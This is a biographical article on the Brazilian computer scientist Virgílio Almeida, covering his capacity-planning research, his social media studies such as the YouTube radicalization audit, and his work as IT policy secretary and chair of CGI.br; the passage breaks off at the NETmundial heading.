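# Virgílio Almeida: computer scientist, Brazilian IT policy secretary and writer on AI governance

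## Who is Virgílio Almeida, and what posts and honors has he held?

Virgílio Augusto Fernandes Almeida is a Brazilian computer scientist who writes about how societies should govern algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). He built his academic career at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Belo Horizonte, where he is now professor emeritus. He is also a faculty associate of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. His early research was on predicting the performance of computer systems. From 2011 to 2015 he ran Brazil's information technology (IT) policy, and in 2014 he chaired NETmundial, a global conference on internet governance in São Paulo.

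People read him on AI largely because of that career. He has an engineer's knowledge of how the systems work, and he has chaired negotiations between governments, companies and civil society over a technology that none of them controls alone. The Berkman Klein Center's profile of him describes his current theoretical work as combining political science and computer science. Its central idea is the "algorithmic institution", which treats an algorithm as a set of rules that shapes collective behavior, much as an electoral system does. Almeida set out the idea with the political scientists Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça and Fernando Filgueiras in *Algorithmic Institutionalism* (2023). He now applies it to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a person or organization with little step-by-step supervision.

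He also writes for general readers in Brazil. He has written for years in a supplement of the newspaper *Estado de Minas*, and since 2019 he has written with the economist Francisco Gaetani in the business daily *Valor Econômico*. These details come from *Virgílio Almeida*, a long 2022 interview in *Pesquisa FAPESP*, the magazine of São Paulo's state research foundation. The interview is also the fullest account of his early career.

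### From the power company to the university

Almeida studied electrical engineering at UFMG and worked as an intern in the university's computing center during his last two years there. When he graduated in 1973, he joined the systems department of Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, in Rio de Janeiro. Two years later he accepted an offer to return to Belo Horizonte and spent the next eight years in the systems planning department of CEMIG, the electricity company of Minas Gerais state. His job was to understand how the company's computer systems worked and think of ways to improve them, which was close to what he later studied as a researcher.

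While at CEMIG, he earned a master's degree in computer science from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) in 1980. His adviser, Daniel Menascé, became a friend and coauthored his books on capacity planning, which means predicting when a computer system will become too slow for its load and what change would prevent it.

He then left CEMIG for a doctorate at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, which he completed in 1987. He returned to Brazil without a job and wanted to live in Belo Horizonte, so he spent two years on a scholarship until a position opened at UFMG in 1989. By then he had worked as an engineer in industry for about ten years, and he told Pesquisa FAPESP that his years at CEMIG had taught him to focus and to pursue results.

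Almeida remained based at UFMG. He was also a visiting professor at Boston University, the Technical University of Catalonia and the Polytechnic Institute of New York University, and held research positions at the Santa Fe Institute and the laboratories of Hewlett-Packard and Xerox, according to *Brazilian Virgílio Almeida receives UNESCO-Uzbekistan AI Ethics Prize* from The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), an academy for science in developing countries. TWAS does not give dates for these posts.

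### Government office, 2011 to 2016

At the end of 2010, Jorge Kalil, a scientist from São Paulo, telephoned Almeida and invited him to a dinner. Kalil was hosting it at home so that a group from the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, to which Almeida belonged, could discuss science and technology. Another guest, Senator Aloizio Mercadante, was about to become minister of science and technology and wanted Almeida to head one of the ministry's five departments. Almeida had never worked in government and was worried about Brasília, which he called "another world". A friend in the philosophy department advised him to keep a formal distance from people there, and he later found the advice very useful. This account is Almeida's own, given about eleven years later. He took leave from UFMG for the job, and Cyber Dialogue's *Virgilio A. F. Almeida*, a profile from his time in office, describes him as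 a professor "on leave for government services".

The department was the Secretariat for IT Policy, known by its Portuguese initials as SEPIN. SEPIN described its task, roughly translated, as formulating, implementing and monitoring public policy for Brazil's information and communications technology sector, to make the sector more capable and more competitive.

As secretary, Almeida also chaired CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which calls its chair the "coordinator". Government, business, civil society and academia jointly set internet policy guidelines on the committee, and no sector holds a majority of the seats. The committee dates from 1995. Its purpose is to coordinate all internet service initiatives in the country, according to *Relatório de Atividades 2016*, the annual report of NIC.br, the nonprofit that carries out the committee's decisions.

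Almeida became secretary in February 2011, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's profile *Virgilio Almeida*. On March 18, CGI.br's *Portaria Interministerial Nº 145, de 18 de Março de 2011* (2011), signed by Mercadante and two other ministers, put him on the committee as the science ministry's representative. He replaced Augusto César Gadelha Vieira. From 2011 to 2015, Almeida also chaired the boards of CEITEC, a government-owned semiconductor company, and of the research network that connects Brazilian universities.

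Almeida stopped being secretary in November 2015. *Governo anuncia mudanças na Finep e na Sepin* (2015), a notice from Anprotec, Brazil's association of business incubators and science parks, reported at the time that the government had published his release from the post in its official gazette on November 16. He was leaving to become a visiting professor at Harvard, and Manoel Augusto Cardoso da Fonseca, from the trade ministry, succeeded him. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace also gives November 2015, and Data Privacy Brasil's profile *Virgílio Almeida* gives 2015, but Pesquisa FAPESP gives his term as 2011 to 2016.

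The confusion probably arose because he stayed on CGI.br after leaving SEPIN. CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 27 de novembro de 2015* (2015) shows him chairing the committee again eleven days after the gazette notice. Six months later, CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 20 de maio de 2016* (2016) still lists him as coordinator and as the science ministry's representative, with Fonseca, by then head of SEPIN, as an alternate member.

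The arrangement ended after a change of government in May 2016, when an interim president took over from Dilma Rousseff and merged the communications ministry into the science ministry. The new ministers' order, *Portaria Interministerial Nº 440, de 22 de junho de 2016* (CGI.br, 2016), replaced Almeida with Maximiliano Martinhão, who already sat on the committee for the communications ministry. The order also changed the holders of four other government seats, so it looks like an ordinary turnover of political appointees, with no sign of a quarrel with Almeida in particular.

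Martinhão chaired the meeting two days later and told the members that the order had appeared in the gazette, according to CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 24 de junho de 2016* (2016). Almeida's term therefore ended between June 22 and June 24, 2016. At the same meeting, the members received Almeida to thank him, and Martinhão announced a plaque for his five years as coordinator. Five years is roughly right for either office, since he was secretary for about four years and nine months and sat on the committee for about five years and three months.

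At that meeting, the members also discussed the NETmundial Initiative, which CGI.br had set up with two international partners to follow up the 2014 conference. Both partners had since decided to leave. Thiago Tavares, who held a civil society seat, wanted Almeida to keep a smaller role by representing CGI.br on a new council for the initiative, since he knew its history and would now have more time. Percival Henriques objected that the project belonged to the committee and not to a person, and Igor de Freitas, of the telecommunications regulator, argued that a sitting member should speak for CGI.br. The committee sent a group of its own members to the next round of talks and left Almeida's role undecided.

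### Harvard, cybersecurity and São Paulo

According to Data Privacy Brasil, Almeida was a visiting professor at Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences in 2016. During the first half of that year, he also chaired a Brazilian government committee.

His longer tie to Harvard is with the Berkman Klein Center. The center calls him a faculty associate, which is an affiliation and not a professorial rank at Harvard. Data Privacy Brasil and the English version of the Pesquisa FAPESP interview both call him an "associate professor" there, which looks like a translation error. The center's list of his work runs from November 2017, when it posted "A Layered Model for AI Governance", to June 2026, so the tie has lasted at least eight years.

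In 2017 Almeida accepted an invitation to join the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group that discussed what states and others should not do to each other's networks. He says it had 25 members. It met in several countries over two years but never in Brazil, which he blames on changes in the Brazilian government: "We lost relevance." He had served in the government that fell in 2016, which may affect how he compares it with its successors.

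The University of São Paulo (USP) named him to the Oscar Sala Chair at its Institute for Advanced Studies in April 2022. He chose to study human-algorithm interaction, particularly what happens when people get used to following recommendations and stop asking whether they wanted what was recommended. His term was to run until April 2023. The university must have renewed or extended it, because Jornal da USP's *USP researchers elected members of the US National Academy of Engineering* (2025) still listed him as the holder in March 2025.

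### Honors

His first major award was Brazil's National Award in Informatics, in 1991, two years after he joined the UFMG faculty. In 2009 he received the Grand Cross of the National Order of Scientific Merit, which the president of Brazil confers. TWAS lists both awards without giving reasons, but he received them before he held any public office, so they can only reflect his work as a scientist. He was already a member of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences by the time of the dinner in 2010. TWAS elected him a fellow in its engineering section that year, according to its directory entry, *Almeida, Virgílio Augusto F*.

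The US National Academy of Engineering elected him an international member in February 2025. Its February 11 announcement cited his contributions to evaluating and modeling the performance of large-scale distributed systems (many computers working together over a network) and "to information technology policies" (National Academy of Engineering, 2025). The program for the October induction ceremony, *Class of 2025 Members and International Members* (National Academy of Engineering, 2025), repeats the citation, which covers both his research and his government work but does not mention AI.

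The Academy counts 129 new members and 21 international ones in that class, while Jornal da USP counts 128 and 22. The difference is the biochemist Katalin Karikó, who is one of 22 people on the international list in the February announcement but appears among the ordinary members in the October program.

Sources conflict more seriously over which academy elected him. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center calls him an elected member of the US National Academy of Sciences, which is separate from the National Academy of Engineering. His name is on neither of the sciences academy's two most recent election lists, published in April 2025 (National Academy of Sciences, 2025) and April 2026. The Center's profile doesn't mention the engineering academy, and the reason it gives for the honor, computer science and the governance of digital technologies, is close to the engineering academy's citation. The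 profile almost certainly names the wrong academy. At least one other detail in it is doubtful, since it dates his book *Capacity Planning for Web Performance* to 1989, the year Tim Berners-Lee first proposed the web.

Almeida's most recent honor is the only one of these he received for work on AI. On November 6, 2025, during UNESCO's General Conference in Samarkand, he received the UNESCO-Uzbekistan Beruniy Prize for Scientific Research on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, in its first edition. The prize is named after the medieval scholar Abu Rayhon Al-Beruniy. Brazil's national commission for UNESCO nominated him, and according to TWAS, he received the prize for his commitment to ethical approaches to digital technology.

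He was one of three laureates. The others were Susan Perry, a human rights specialist, and Claudia Roda, a computer scientist, whose research deals with young people, privacy and education. According to UNRIC's call for nominations, *UNESCO-Uzbekistan Beruniy Prize for Scientific Research on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, each winner receives a medal, a certificate and $30,000.

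## What did Almeida's computer science research contribute?

Almeida is known as a computer scientist mainly for his work on capacity planning, which he did for decades with Daniel Menascé, his former master's adviser. He later also used measurement to study the people using computer systems, first online shoppers and then social media users. He did nearly all of this work with others, and one of his students was often the first author of the later studies.

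### Capacity planning as a method

Almeida and Menascé taught capacity planning as a series of steps. The planner first learns how the system is built and what its users expect, such as an agreed response time. The next step is to describe the load, meaning which kinds of request arrive, how often, and how much work each causes. The planner then measures the running system and uses the results to build a queueing model, which treats each processor or disk as a service counter with a waiting line.

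The model has to reproduce the response times that the planner has already measured. If it doesn't, the planner corrects it before using it for prediction. The planner can then test next year's load or a faster disk in the model and compare the result with the cost. Many designs can run the same web service, and Almeida and Menascé (2002) argued in *Capacity planning an essential tool for managing Web services* that finding the most cost-effective one takes this kind of quantitative comparison.

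George Mason University's *Menasce Books*, Menascé's own list, gives five books, all published by Prentice Hall. Almeida is a coauthor of every one.

| Year | Title | Third author | Translations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | *Capacity Planning and Performance Modeling* | Lawrence Dowdy | |
| 1998 | *Capacity Planning for Web Performance* | | |
| 2000 | *Scaling for E-Business* | | Korean |
| 2002 | *Capacity Planning for Web Services* | | Russian, Portuguese |
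| 2004 | *Performance by Design* | Lawrence Dowdy | |

The University of South Florida's *Other Resources for Capacity Planning* also gives 1998 for *Capacity Planning for Web Performance*, so the 1989 date in the Berkman Klein Center's profile is probably a typo with the last two digits swapped. The web services book is dated 2001 on its own page at George Mason University and 2002 on Menascé's list.

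Almeida told Pesquisa FAPESP that he and Menascé had written six books together, but the number seems to be five. The magazine credits him with a total of six coauthored books in English, and that total probably includes *Governance for the Digital World* (2020), which he wrote without Menascé.

### The laws behind the predictions

The method needs little data. In *Quantifying Performance Models*, a chapter of *Performance by Design*, Menascé, Dowdy and Almeida begin with two things that are easy to measure over a period, which are how many requests the system completed and how long each resource was busy. They calculate the main quantities from these measurements.

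- Throughput, X, is the number of requests completed per second.
- Utilization, U, is the share of the time that a resource is busy.
- Service demand, D, is the total time one request needs from one resource, not counting waiting. It equals utilization divided by throughput: D = U/X.
- Little's law connects the average number of requests in the system, N, with throughput and the average response time, R: N = X × R.

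The chapter explains Little's law with a pub. The average number of people inside equals the rate at which people leave multiplied by the average length of a visit. The law applies to almost any system, provided that nothing is created or destroyed inside it (in the pub, a birth or a fatal fight would be an exception). If a database has 16 transactions in progress on average and completes 3.8 per second, each transaction takes about 4.2 seconds on average.

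Predicting the response time at a heavier load takes one more formula:

R = D/(1 − U)

Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge derive the formula. A new request waits for the N requests already there and then needs service itself, so R = N × D + D. By Little's law, N = X × R, and X × D is the utilization, U. Therefore R = U × R + D, which rearranges to R = D / (1 − U).

The derivation assumes that the queue ahead of a new request is of average length. That is reasonable when requests arrive at random and independently, but bursts make the real waits longer. It also assumes that the request being served has, on average, as much work left as a new one.

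The term 1 − U explains why systems slow down so suddenly. At 50% utilization a request takes twice its service demand, and at 95% it takes twenty times. Menascé (2004), in *Performance Engineering Methodology*, gives an example in which a request needing 0.05 seconds of processor time spends one second at the processor.

Almeida and Menascé contributed a method for applying these laws that a working engineer could follow, with worked cases and Excel workbooks that solve the models, and they extended it to the web and online commerce. The laws themselves came from other researchers. Jain (2015), in lecture slides, credits Jeffrey Buzen with identifying the basic set in 1976, and Buzen extended it with Peter Denning in 1978. Little's law is named after J. C. Little, who published a proof in 1961.

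People who knew the theory well saw that as new. Leonard Kleinrock of UCLA wrote on the jacket of one of the web books, as reproduced by the bookseller ValoreBooks, that "no simple and practical treatment has been offered before". Denning called the book "a first". Jacket endorsements are marketing, but Denning had helped develop the laws and was well placed to judge what the book added.

### A worked example

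The following server is a hypothetical example. Its processor figures match the opening problem in *Quantifying Performance Models*, but the disk is not from the book.

The server completes 1,800 requests in 60 seconds. The processor is busy for 36 of those seconds and the disk for 45. Throughput is 30 requests per second, and utilization is 60% for the processor and 75% for the disk. Dividing utilization by throughput gives service demands of 0.020 seconds for the processor and 0.025 seconds for the disk. A request spends 0.020/(1 − 0.60) = 0.05 seconds at the processor and 0.025/(1 − 0.75) = 0.10 seconds at the disk, or 0.15 seconds in all.

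The disk needs 0.025 seconds per request, so it limits the system to 1/0.025 = 40 requests per second, however fast the processor is.

| | 30 requests/s | 36 requests/s | 36 requests/s, disk twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor utilization | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| Disk utilization | 75% | 90% | 45% |
| Time at processor | 0.05 s | 0.07 s | 0.07 s |
| Time at disk | 0.10 s | 0.25 s | 0.02 s |
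| Total response time | 0.15 s | 0.32 s | 0.09 s |
| Maximum throughput | 40/s | 40/s | 50/s |

A 20% rise in load more than doubles the response time, and almost all of the extra delay is at the disk. Doubling the disk's speed cuts the response time to about 0.09 seconds, less than before the load grew. The processor then limits throughput to 50 requests per second, and an even faster disk would not raise that limit.

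The book's examples show the same pattern. In one, the load on a web server grows fivefold and the response time for ordinary pages grows by a factor of 15.5, from 0.06 to 0.93 seconds. In another, a database server has three unequally loaded disks. Replacing the busiest disk with one twice as fast raises the maximum throughput from 7.04 to 9.26 transactions per second. Spreading the work evenly over the three old disks raises it to 9.12, nearly as much, without buying anything.

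### From requests to shoppers

The web made the first step, describing the load, much harder. A company's internal system has a fairly predictable set of users, while a website's traffic comes in bursts and concentrates on a few popular pages.

Almeida studied web traffic from the mid-1990s. His dblp bibliography, *Virgílio A. F. Almeida*, lists a 1996 paper on "reference locality" with Azer Bestavros, Mark Crovella and Adriana de Oliveira. Locality is users' tendency to request files that someone requested recently, or to request certain files close together. Websites and networks keep copies of recently requested files in a fast store called a cache, which helps only if people request the same files again soon. For each request, the four researchers counted how many different files users had requested since the last request for the same one. They found that the pattern depended on the order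 of requests as well as the popularity of files, so a realistic test of a web server has to imitate both.

In 1999, Menascé, Almeida, Rodrigo Fonseca and Marco Mendes moved from studying single requests to studying a customer's whole visit to an online shop. In their diagram, called a customer behavior model graph, each point is an action the customer can take, such as searching, adding an item to the cart or paying. Each arrow gives the probability that the customer goes from one action to the next. The researchers grouped similar visits from a shop's server logs and drew a graph for each group.

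A planner can use such a graph to work out how many searches an average visit includes and what share of visits ends in a purchase. Multiplying the searches and payments by their service demands gives the load on each machine. Because the graph also describes how people behave, a shop owner could use it for purposes other than capacity planning. The pair included the idea in *Scaling for E-Business* the following year.

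dblp lists Almeida as a coauthor of "Measuring the behaviour of a world-wide web server" in 1997 and "Characterizing user behavior in online social networks" in 2009. By the 2010s his group was studying stereotypes and values. He told Pesquisa FAPESP about a program by his student Camila Araújo that searched Google and Bing in 42 countries for pictures of beautiful and ugly women. Software then estimated the age and race of the women shown. In Nigeria and Kenya the typical "beautiful" result was a young blonde woman. Countries that shared a language had similar results. Pictures from the richest English-speaking countries dominated the English-language results, so people in former British colonies saw them too.

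### The YouTube audit

The best-known of these studies is about political extremism. Journalists and campaigners had suggested that YouTube led people step by step toward the far right, but nobody had tested the claim on a large scale. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) tried to do so in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*. Manoel Horta Ribeiro did most of the work as a master's student at UFMG, where Almeida and Wagner Meira Jr. co-supervised him.

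The researchers collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels, with more than 72 million comments by about 6 million users. They sorted the channels into four groups:

- 85 belonged to the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily holding extreme views.
- 112 were "alt-lite", whose creators reject white supremacism but often flirt with its ideas.
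- 84 were "alt-right", with openly white supremacist ideas such as a white ethnostate.
- 68 were ordinary media channels, for comparison.

Viewing histories are private, so the researchers followed comments. They identified people who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos, and checked what those people commented on in 2018. About 12% of those they could still track, more than 60,000 people, had commented on at least one alt-right video. Among people who had commented only on media channels, the share was about 5%.

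They also traced people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 back to their earlier comments. Roughly 40% had previously commented only on the two milder groups, while media channels never accounted for more than 6%. Most of the movement came from the alt-lite, the group closest to the alt-right. Among people with one or two alt-right comments in 2018, 23.3% had started with alt-lite channels alone and 7.6% with the Intellectual Dark Web alone.

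The team read 900 random comments from the three political groups and found only five that criticized the video, so commenting is a reasonable sign of sympathy, though not proof of agreement. Almeida went beyond this evidence when he told Pesquisa FAPESP that a political centrist could be radicalized to the point of promoting white supremacy. The researchers measured who commented where, not what people believed or promoted.

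They also tested YouTube's recommendations, collecting more than 2 million between May and July 2019. A simulated user who started on an alt-lite channel and followed five recommended channels at random came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 tries. When the user followed recommended videos instead, this happened about once in 2,000 tries. The researchers collected the recommendations without logging in, so they saw none of the personalized ones that real users get, and they had no record of what YouTube had recommended in earlier years.

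The audit is therefore good evidence that people moved toward extreme channels, but weak evidence about why. Almeida himself says "we weren't able to identify the role of the algorithm". He blames the companies for not sharing how their algorithms work, and this became part of his case for opening them to outside scrutiny.

Later research weakens the claim that YouTube leads people to far-right videos through one recommendation after another. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022), a study of religiously intolerant videos in Arabic, summarizes research in which most viewers reached far-right videos from search results, the YouTube home page or another website. In the audit's own simulation, too, chains of recommended videos hardly ever led to the alt-right. The algorithm may still have some effect, because YouTube also chooses what to show on each user's home page. Most likely, many viewers were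 already looking for this material or had links to it from elsewhere, and personal recommendations have a smaller effect than critics feared, though it is still hard to measure from outside.

### Recent studies: Discord and climate denial

Almeida's group still uses this approach, now with larger datasets and AI models that do much of the sorting. For *Analyzing Political Discourse on Discord during the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, Buzelin, Malaquias and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30 million messages from 81 public political servers on Discord, a chat platform where users run their own communities, and used a classifier to detect hate speech. Sexist messages became more common on Republican-aligned servers after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, and rose less on Democratic-aligned ones. Even at their peak, they made up only 0.55% of messages.

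The comparison between the parties also rests on little data. Only seven servers were Republican-aligned and nine Democratic-aligned, and together they supplied about 3% of the users' messages. The rest came from servers with no declared side.

The newest study, *Mapping Emerging Climate Misinformation Playbooks in the Global South* (Locatelli, Dong and colleagues, 2026), examined 226,775 climate-related videos in Portuguese on Brazilian YouTube from 2019 to 2025. Almeida is the last of its seven authors. The study distinguishes two kinds of climate denial. "Old denial" rejects the science, as in a video titled "The Great Global Warming Hoax". "New denial" accepts that the climate is changing, or avoids the question, and attacks the proposed solutions and the people behind them, as in a video titled "They want to implement a climate lockdown".

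An AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, labeled each video based on its title, description and transcript. Of the videos from 2019, it labeled 753 as old denial and 546 as new denial. By 2024, new denial was more common, with 709 videos compared with 426 for old denial. The number of channels posting new denial also grew about 3.5 times as fast as the number posting old denial. Individual creators still made most of the videos, but from 2023 traditional news outlets and independent digital media also posted more new denial.

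New denial is also harder to recognize as misinformation. These videos were 19.6 percentage points more likely than other climate videos to use emotional appeals, but also 7.1 points more likely to cite statistics. They averaged about 12,500 views, compared with 7,800 for old denial and about 17,200 for ordinary climate videos. Together, the two kinds of denial made up less than 3% of the collection. YouTube's climate policy covers only content that disputes the existence or causes of climate change, so most new denial does not break it.

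The evidence for the shift depends on how accurately the model labeled the videos. Two of the researchers labeled 702 videos by hand to check it. The model was right 90% of the time about whether a video contained denial, but only 77% when it also had to distinguish old denial from new. If the error rate stayed steady, mistakes would be more likely to blur a real change than to create a false one, so the reversal between 2019 and 2024 is probably real. The exact counts are less reliable. Denial is rare in the collection, so mislabeling even 1% of the videos without it would add more than 2,000 false cases to a total of about 6,000.

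View counts do not show whether anyone changed their mind. Seven years after the radicalization audit, Locatelli, Almeida and their colleagues still could not tell from outside YouTube how many of the views came from its recommendations.

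## What did Almeida do as IT policy secretary and head of CGI.br?

In Brasília, Almeida ran an industrial policy at SEPIN made up of grants, tax relief and a certificate for Brazilian software. He also chaired negotiations at CGI.br over how to govern the internet, which is what people outside Brazil mostly know him for.

### A program for Brazilian software

In August 2012 Brazil's science ministry, MCTI, launched TI Maior (roughly "Greater IT") to build up the country's software and IT services industry. The ministry announced about R$500 million for 2012 to 2015, then worth US$248 million, according to RCR Wireless News' *Brazil announces $248M investment to boost software, IT services*. Most of the money was to come through two public agencies, Finep, which finances innovation, and CNPq, which pays for research.

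*TI Maior*, MCTI's program document, reported about 8,520 companies in the sector. Of those that developed software, 94% were micro or small firms. The ministry wanted Brazil's annual IT exports to grow from US$2.4 billion to US$20 billion by 2022, and skilled jobs from 1.2 million to 2.1 million. It planned to support startups, train young people, attract foreign research centers and favor software developed in Brazil in government purchasing.

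Almeida's secretariat was responsible for the program, but he did not run it alone. Marco Antonio Raupp was the minister, and Rafael Henrique Moreira, general coordinator for software and IT services, represented the ministry at an April 2012 Senate hearing on software policy.

ABES, the Brazilian Association of Software Companies, supported the program at its launch. Its president, Gérson Schmitt, said the program could restore the sector's strategic importance, according to ABES. Almeida said one of the biggest challenges would be narrowing the scientific and technological gap between Brazil and the most developed countries.

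### Start-Up Brasil

Under the startup scheme, the government first chose accelerators, companies that coach and invest in new businesses, and then invited startups to apply. Each selected startup could receive up to R$200,000 in research grants, and its accelerator had to put in at least R$20,000 as a gift, a loan or a purchase of shares. The support lasted up to a year.

Softex, an association that promotes Brazilian software, managed the scheme. Its president told senators that the secretary, Almeida, chaired its board, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 9ª Reunião* (2012).

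The ministry aimed to support 150 startups by 2014. It backed 183 of 2,855 proposals in two rounds, the second of which ran into 2015, according to the *Relatório de Auditoria Anual de Contas 2015 SEPIN* by CGU, the federal government's internal auditor. The scheme therefore met its numerical target, though perhaps a little late.

It is harder to tell whether the startups did better because of it. SEPIN's *Relatório de Gestão do Exercício de 2014* (2015) reported that 68.8% of the first group, which began in June 2013, had reached a significant milestone, which could be a new product, doubled revenue or outside investment. In early figures from February 2015, private investment in the startups also exceeded the public money. These results are encouraging, but the startups reported the milestones themselves, and a funded software company would be expected to develop a new product anyway. SEPIN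 did not compare the funded startups with similar ones it had turned down.

A planned call for another 100 startups in 2015 never took place, because the money ran out.

### Certics

Since 2010, Brazilian law had allowed the government to give preference to products developed in the country when buying goods, but officials had no agreed way of deciding which software qualified. Certics, a voluntary certificate, was meant to provide one.

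Assessors asked whether developing the product had built up skills and technological independence in Brazil, not who owned the company. MCTI's *CERTICS*, a ministry presentation, describes 24 expected results in five areas: development, technology management, business management, partnerships, and the management of people, processes and knowledge. The results included working out the software's requirements in Brazil and controlling the important technologies in the product. A company registered online and submitted evidence, and assessors visited for a day. SEPIN then issued the certificate.

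ABES objected to the first version. Schmitt argued that the ministry had never clearly defined "national software", so the certificate would add cost and paperwork without improving Brazilian software. He also expected that most micro and small companies would be unable to meet the requirements, a serious objection because nearly all developers in the sector were small. On December 12, 2012, ABES, Softex and two other bodies gave the ministry a counterproposal.

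SEPIN launched the method in June 2013, after a public consultation, and began using it that September. By December 2014 it had issued 15 certificates, and 51 applications had entered preliminary review that year. The low number is consistent with Schmitt's warning but does not prove he was right about the final version, because the certificate was new and companies that did not sell to the government had little reason to apply.

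### What the auditors found

The third large part of TI Maior was Brasil Mais TI, a free online training platform. The government wanted to train 50,000 new professionals by 2014. By the end of that year, the platform had more than 134,000 registered users, who had completed over 257,000 courses. These figures show strong demand, but they don't measure how many users became trained professionals.

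CGU examined the small budget line that SEPIN controlled directly, worth R$2.5 million to R$3 million a year. SEPIN committed 90% of it in 2013 and 79% in 2014, but only 46% in 2015. The auditors attributed the drop partly to the change of secretary that year, since the secretary had to authorize the spending. People interviewed at SEPIN also told them that someone had insisted on holding back the year's budget until a new secretary took over. SEPIN itself cited federal budget cuts. Most of TI Maior's money was to come from Finep and CNPq, so this audit cannot show how much of the R$500 million the government spent.

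The auditors also found no direct link between Start-Up Brasil and the targets in the government's four-year plan, which were for semiconductors and professional training. SEPIN replied that supporting startups also develops skills. The auditors were not persuaded, and the next four-year plan included a separate target for startups.

Their most serious criticism concerned tax relief under the Informatics Law of 1991, which lowered taxes for technology manufacturers that carried out certain production steps in Brazil and invested in research. By 2015 this relief cost about R$5 billion a year, ten times what the government had announced for all four years of TI Maior. Each company had to send SEPIN an annual report on its research spending, and SEPIN was supposed to check it.

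CGU's audit for 2013 found that SEPIN had not analyzed the reports behind 82% of the R$18 billion in tax relief that companies used between 2008 and 2012. If a company had broken the conditions for the relief, the government might find out too late to recover the money. A later audit found that SEPIN still had not assessed the reports of the ten largest beneficiaries, which had received more than R$10 billion. SEPIN had no formal rule for checking the biggest cases first until May 2016, after Almeida had left.

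Almeida inherited part of this backlog when he took office in 2011. SEPIN blamed the complexity of the work, staff shortages and a tight budget. The number of companies and institutions it dealt with was growing by about 25% a year. SEPIN had 50 employees at the end of 2013, up from 30 a year earlier, and later estimated that it needed 191. It had too few staff to check everything, but that does not explain why it left the largest cases until last.

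CEITEC, the state chipmaker whose board Almeida chaired, had sales of about R$3 million in 2014 and expected to cover its own costs by 2018, according to SEPIN. President Jair Bolsonaro's government ordered its closure in 2020, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government reversed the decision in 2023.

### How CGI.br reaches decisions

CGI.br has 21 members:

- nine from government
- four from business
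- four from civil society
- three from academia
- one internet expert

A majority takes eleven votes, so even the government needs at least two votes from other members. The committee cannot pass laws, but it sets guidelines for registering addresses that end in ".br" and recommends security practices, among other things.

Almeida told Pesquisa FAPESP that he avoided votes during his five years in the chair, "because they separate people and create groups". He preferred to negotiate until all the members could accept a decision. In his experience this took longer, but people accepted the result more readily and it lasted. The drawback is that a determined minority can delay or weaken a decision, which later became a problem at NETmundial.

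### Snowden and the call for a conference

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had taken from the agency. In September, Brazilian television reported that the agency had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and on Petrobras. At the United Nations later that month, Rousseff condemned the spying and called for new international rules for the internet.

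The disclosures also drew attention to ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. It was based in California and subject to US law, although its decisions affected every country. In October, Rousseff and ICANN's chief executive, Fadi Chehadé, agreed that Brazil would host a conference.

Almeida remembers being at a meeting in Seoul when Raupp telephoned and told him to go to Bali, because Brazil was arranging an international meeting. This fits the dates of the Seoul conference on cyberspace, held in mid-October, and the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which met in Bali the following week. He is less exact about Snowden's disclosures, which he places in "late 2013". Almeida became involved after Rousseff had made her appeal, and he prepared and then chaired Brazil's meeting.

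### The Marco Civil da Internet

The disclosures also revived a bill that had been stuck in Congress, the Marco Civil da Internet, which sets out the rights and duties of internet users, companies and the state. Pesquisa FAPESP credits Almeida with overseeing its creation, but that overstates his role.

Most of the bill was drafted before Almeida took office. In 2009, when Augusto Gadelha was chair, CGI.br adopted ten principles for the internet, including privacy, freedom of expression and net neutrality. Later that year, the Ministry of Justice and the Getulio Vargas Foundation's law school in Rio de Janeiro opened an online consultation on a draft law that drew on those principles. Rousseff sent the bill to Congress in August 2011, six months after Almeida took office. The rapporteur, Congressman Alessandro Molon, rewrote it and negotiated the compromises needed to pass it. Almeida chaired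 CGI.br while the committee supported the bill, and he prepared the conference that served as a deadline for Congress.

The hardest dispute was over net neutrality, the rule that companies carrying internet traffic may not favor or slow down data because of its origin, destination or content. A telephone company cannot block Skype, for example, even though Skype competes with its own calls. Telecommunications companies opposed the rule. The final law allows exceptions only for technical necessity and emergency services, and the president must consult CGI.br and the telecommunications regulator before defining them.

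Almeida says Rousseff worked with congressional leaders to get the law passed in time for NETmundial. The dates support his account. The lower house approved the bill on March 25, 2014, the Senate approved it on April 22, and Rousseff signed it the next day at the opening of the conference.

### The rule on users' content

Under Article 19 of the law, a platform had to pay damages for a user's post only if it ignored a court order to remove it. For intimate images published without consent, ignoring a notice from the victim was enough to make the platform liable.

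The law protected platforms from paying damages if they left a post up until a judge ruled on it. Platforms remained free to remove posts under their own policies, although Almeida told Pesquisa FAPESP that content "can only be removed with a court order".

The argument for the rule is that a platform that could be sued over every complaint will delete lawful posts to be safe. Almeida believes the 2018 election would have been even more confused without it, because politicians could have pressed platforms to remove anything they disliked. The argument against it is that court cases are slow and harmful posts spread quickly, so victims suffer while they wait for a ruling.

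Brazil's Supreme Court largely accepted the second argument. On June 26, 2025, it ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, because it did not protect fundamental rights and democracy well enough. Until Congress passes a new law, the following rules apply:

- For most unlawful content, a platform can be liable if it fails to act after a private notice.
- For defamation and other offenses against a person's honor, a court order is still necessary.
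- For unlawful advertisements and posts spread by networks of bots, the court presumes that the platform is liable even without a notice.
- For the gravest content, such as child sexual abuse, terrorism and incitement to suicide, platforms must act on their own initiative. They are liable for systemic failures, not for a single post that they missed.

Email and private messaging services keep the original protection. The ruling did not touch net neutrality.

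### NETmundial

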